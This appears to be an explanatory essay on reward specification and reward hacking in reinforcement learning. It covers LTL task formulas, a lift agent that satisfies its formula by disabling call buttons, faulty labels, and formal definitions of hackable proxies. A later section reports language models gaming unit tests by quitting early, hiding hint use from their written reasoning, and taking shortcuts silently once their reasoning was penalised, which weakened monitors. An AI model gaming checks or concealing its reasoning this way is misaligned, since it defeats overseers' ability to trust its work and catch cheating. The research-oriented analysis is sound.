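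Every faithful reward leads to this behaviour. Some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, so every optimal policy under a faithful reward must also do so, and therefore cannot run the lift. A crude reward of 1 for each grant would have kept the lift running, although it is not faithful to the formula.

The usual repair adds the condition that requests keep coming:

(G F request) ∧ G (request → F grant)

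Switching off the buttons now has satisfaction probability 0, and running the lift still has 0.98 as long as people keep calling it. *SpecRLBench* writes its response tasks this way. In one of them, a robot must visit a blue zone infinitely often, go on to a green zone after each visit, and never enter a yellow or magenta one. The repair works well there because the robot makes its own "requests" by going to the blue zone. In the office building, other people make them, and the repaired formula still has gaps:

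- The agent can switch off the buttons on nineteen of twenty floors, because calls from the last floor are enough.
- Someone who waits a week for the lift counts as served.
- If the tenants move out, the agent fails however well it served them. If it can trigger a call itself, it can avoid this by answering calls that nobody made.

The designer could instead require that all the buttons always work. The agent is then no longer responsible for how often people call, but it can still prevent requests by locking the lobby doors. A deadline for each grant would rule out the week-long wait, but it would also give the agent more reason to lock the lobby, since every real request would be harder to satisfy.

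### Faulty labels and unintended routes

The lift's formula lacked a condition, but a formula can also be right while its labels are wrong, because in real systems the labels often come from a sensor or a trained classifier. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, cite a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so the model that evaluated its success wrongly registered a grasp. If a real grasp succeeds 90% of the time and blocking the camera produces the label "grasped" 99% of the time, a reward faithful to "eventually grasped" makes the robot block the camera.

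On infinite runs, even rare errors can make a task meaningless. Suppose a guard must visit a gate infinitely often, and at each step the sensor has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly reporting a visit. Even if the guard never leaves his hut, the sensor will report infinitely many visits with probability 1. Every policy satisfies the task as labelled, so every policy is optimal. If the task is instead "never enter the danger zone", a false alarm is bound to occur eventually, so every policy fails. The same happens when every action carries a small risk of a crash. Errors this rare would barely affect a discounted reward.

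Sometimes the labels are right, but the agent succeeds by a route that nobody intended. Skalse and colleagues cite a circuit that Bird and Layzell evolved in 2002. The circuit had no oscillator of its own and instead picked up radio signals from the oscillators of nearby computers. A condition forbidding outside signals could be called missing here too, but designers can forbid only the routes they have thought of, and a search is useful partly because it finds others.

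### How often people misread and miswrite formulas

Designers also make plain mistakes in the logic. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied such mistakes in four rounds over two years. In the first, 90 students on a university logic course wrote questions for one another, and the team picked out the ones that revealed the most misunderstandings. The team then gave such questions to 57 students from the next year's course and to 29 researchers who had used LTL before. Finally, they asked 11 students to think aloud while answering. The questions described simple devices, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

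| Group | Wrong when putting a formula into English | Wrong when putting English into a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

These rates probably overstate how often people make mistakes in ordinary work, because the researchers chose questions that had caused trouble before, and participants were supposed to check only the syntax of their formulas, not their meaning. The 28% figure also comes from only 58 formulas. Still, more than a quarter of the experienced users' answers were wrong, even though the formulas were short and described three lights.

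The commonest mistake in writing was to leave out an "always". In the lift example, this would give

request → F grant

which concerns only the first step. If nobody presses a button at that moment, every run satisfies the formula, and a faithful reward makes every policy optimal, including leaving everyone stranded.

The most common mistake in reading formulas was about "until". The formula ψ U φ requires φ to happen eventually, but half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 read it as allowing φ never to happen. Another recurring mistake was to write "G red U not red" for a light that stays on for a while and then goes off. Under the standard definition, this formula is true whenever the light is off at the first step, although Greenman and colleagues call it unsatisfiable.

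### When a proxy rises and the true objective falls

Skalse and colleagues give a general definition of what goes wrong in such cases. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimising an imperfect stand-in, or *proxy*, leads to poor results on the true objective. Write J_proxy(π) and J_true(π) for a policy's two values. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

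Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true value. If no such policies exist, the pair is *unhackable*.

Their main example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean and earns a separate reward for each. The table compares their conclusions with inclusion, which requires every policy that is optimal for the proxy to be optimal for the true reward too.

| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy | Unhackable? | Inclusion? |
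|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | yes | no |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | no | no |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | yes | yes |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | no | yes |

Neither property implies the other. With the proxy (1, 1, 0), a higher proxy value never means a lower true value, but the robot can maximise the proxy while leaving the kitchen dirty. With the true reward (1, 1.5, 3), cleaning all three rooms is the only optimal policy for both rewards, so inclusion holds. But if the robot switches from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning the attic and bedroom, the proxy rises from 1 to 2 while the true reward falls from 3 to 2.5. A designer who stops training at that point ends up with a worse policy than before the switch, even though inclusion holds.

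The table assumes that the robot doesn't choose at random. If it may, even the two unhackable pairs become hackable. Take the true reward (1, 1, 1) and the proxy (1, 1, 0), and compare two policies:

- Always clean only the attic. The proxy value is 1 and the true value is 1.
- Always clean the kitchen, and also clean the attic with probability 0.9. The proxy value is 0.9 and the true value is 1.9.

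Skalse and colleagues prove that when all memoryless policies are available, including random ones, the two rewards in an unhackable pair either rank all policies in the same order or at least one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof is easiest for policies with memory, which can pick one of several plans at random at the start and stick to it.

1. If neither reward is constant and the pair is unhackable, some policy is best for both rewards and some policy is worst for both.
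2. Mixing these two in different proportions gives every value in between. So any policy π has the same proxy value as a mixture with some share α of the best policy, and the same true value as a mixture with some share β.
3. If α and β differ, take the mixture with a share halfway between them. One reward ranks it above π and the other ranks it below, so the pair is hackable.
4. Hence α equals β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies in the same way.

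Considering only policies nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't help, because Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for those. But for any finite set of policies, such as the deterministic memoryless ones, there are unhackable pairs of reward functions that rank the policies differently.

The argument about mixtures relies on little more than the fact that a mixture's value is the average of its parts' values, which is also true of satisfaction probabilities. So if the designer's real aim is also an expected value, a formula that ranks even one pair of policies differently from that aim is hackable, unless the formula ranks all policies as equal.

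Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is very strict. A pair counts as hackable even if the only problem is a policy that scores badly on the proxy but very well on the true objective, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change. A hackable proxy also doesn't always lead to hacking in practice. They cite Pan and others (2022), who built proxies by hand for nine settings and found hacking in five.

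Laidlaw and others, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), reject the definition as too restrictive and instead compare the result with a *reference policy*, such as the system's ordinary behaviour. Their definition requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward under the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition so that such a proxy is hackable if its optimal policy has a lower true value than the reference policy. By this test, the last row of the table shows no hacking, because the proxy's optimal policy cleans everything. The lift is still a clear case of hacking, because ordinary lift service is better than dead buttons. This test seems more useful for judging a finished system, but like inclusion, it covers only optimal policies.

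### Refining a task automatically

Some methods repair the formula during training. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2026), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, present one called AutoSpec. It works with SpectRL, a language for tasks that combine steps of the form "reach this region while staying within that one". A graph represents the task, with regions as nodes and steps as edges, and the learner trains a separate policy for each edge. If a policy's success rate is below a chosen threshold, AutoSpec samples runs and tries four changes in turn:

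1. It shrinks the target region to the part that successful runs reached, and removes places where runs ended badly from the safe region.
2. It adds a waypoint, based on the midpoints of successful runs.
3. It divides the starting region into points that led to success and points that led to failure, and keeps the former.
4. It looks for a detour through another region that is already in the graph.

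AutoSpec keeps the first refinement of the task that raises the success rate above the threshold. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the refined task also satisfies the original. A policy that satisfies the refined task with probability 0.85 therefore satisfies the original with probability at least 0.85. But the best policy for the refined task may not be the best for the original, because a refinement can exclude good runs as well as bad ones.

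In tests in a small world of rooms, each kind of change raised the success rate. When part of the target region was a trap, shrinking the region raised the rate from 15% to 85%. Enlarging the area to avoid around a dangerous passage raised it from 30% to 75%, and adding a waypoint to a long route raised it from 20% to 90%. Restricting the starting region raised it from 40% to 80%, but this change removes starting points from which the goal is unreachable, so it doesn't help a robot that still has to start from one of them.

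In randomly generated worlds of 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the success rate from about 20% to about 60%, and the average running time rose from 240 to 390 seconds. However, AutoSpec needs successful runs from the learner. With a second learning algorithm that spread its effort over all the edges at once, several edges had no successful runs for AutoSpec to use.

Ambadkar and colleagues call a task "under-specified" when it is correct but too coarse to learn from. AutoSpec makes such a task narrower and easier to learn, and guarantees that any behavior satisfying the narrower task also satisfies the original formula. It would not help with the lift. SpectRL cannot express a request-and-grant task that never ends, and even if AutoSpec could handle one, the success rate with the buttons off would be 100%, so AutoSpec would change nothing.

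### Language models trained on pass-or-fail checks

Developers now train language models to write code by running the code against *unit tests*, which compare its output with known answers. The model gets a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. Like any single undiscounted reward for success at the end of an episode, this one is perfectly faithful to its task, "the tests pass". The difficulties with discounting and endless runs don't arise, and the only gap is between passing the tests and writing the program the user wanted.

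Suppose a sorting function is judged by three tests. A model that tries to write a general function passes all three 70% of the time, while one that stores the three expected answers always passes. If the task is written as "pass these tests", a faithful reward favors storing the answers. Hidden tests would prevent this, but they wouldn't stop a program from interfering with the testing itself. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), OpenAI observed such interference in 2025, when a model learned to quit the tests early so that they appeared to pass. A monitor given only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, and one also given its written reasoning caught 95%.

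Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tests the same problem by rewarding models for choosing wrong answers that a hint in the question pointed to. The models learned to choose the hinted answer in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test environments their reasoning mentioned using the hint less than 2% of the time. The result shows how thoroughly training exploits a flawed check. Because the flaw was deliberate, it doesn't show how often real checks have such flaws.

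A penalty can fail in the same way as a reward. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to Google's safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and not part of any production model, and signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention them less.

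If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while those the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The penalty depended on whether the reasoning mentioned a shortcut, as a proxy for whether the model took one, and training made that proxy less accurate. Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The OpenAI figures show the risk of such a penalty, since the monitor needed the reasoning to catch most of the cheating.

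### Why a written task is still worth having

A formula can be wrong, but other people can read it and may notice the mistake, such as a missing "always" in LTL, before training starts. A reward model with millions of learned weights contains no readable statement of the task for them to check.

The designer can also test a formula on a few short runs written by hand. For the lift, one of these should be a run in which nobody ever calls it. The formula would be satisfied, which would reveal the problem. People seem to be better at judging runs than at writing formulas. When Greenman and colleagues asked whether a given run satisfied a given formula, the errors they classified came to about 12% of the 57 students' answers and 3% of the researchers'. The corresponding figures for writing formulas were 47% and 28%, but this comparison overstates the difference in skill because guessing on a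 yes-or-no question is right half the time. Even so, Greenman and colleagues suggest that some of the misreadings might not have happened if they had also asked for one run that satisfies the formula and one that doesn't.

With a model of the environment, the designer can check for vacuous success directly. A model checker can compute the highest probability of satisfying the lift's formula while no request ever occurs:

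G (request → F grant) ∧ G ¬request

If the highest probability of preventing all requests equals the highest probability of satisfying the original formula, then preventing all requests is an optimal policy. We can check this without training the agent, and the check finds the problem whether the agent would prevent requests by switching off the buttons or by locking the lobby.

Evaluators can also judge a trained policy without using its reward. *SpecRLBench* sets the reward to 0 by default and lets each method supply its own, but evaluates every method using the true labels of its simulated worlds. On response tasks with forbidden zones in its navigation environment, three methods violated the safety condition in 44%, 32% and 5% of runs. Skalse and colleagues recommend treating a learned reward as a way to produce a policy in a controlled setting, and validating that policy before deploying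 it. For the lift, evaluators could check a condition that was not used in training, such as "on every working day, the lift carries someone from each floor".

These checks work best when the propositions are easy to measure, as with lift doors and call buttons. No sensor detects whether an answer is helpful or an essay is honest. A designer can still write "always honest" as a formula, but a person or a classifier has to label which outputs are honest, and for a capable enough learner, fooling the labeller may be easier than being honest.
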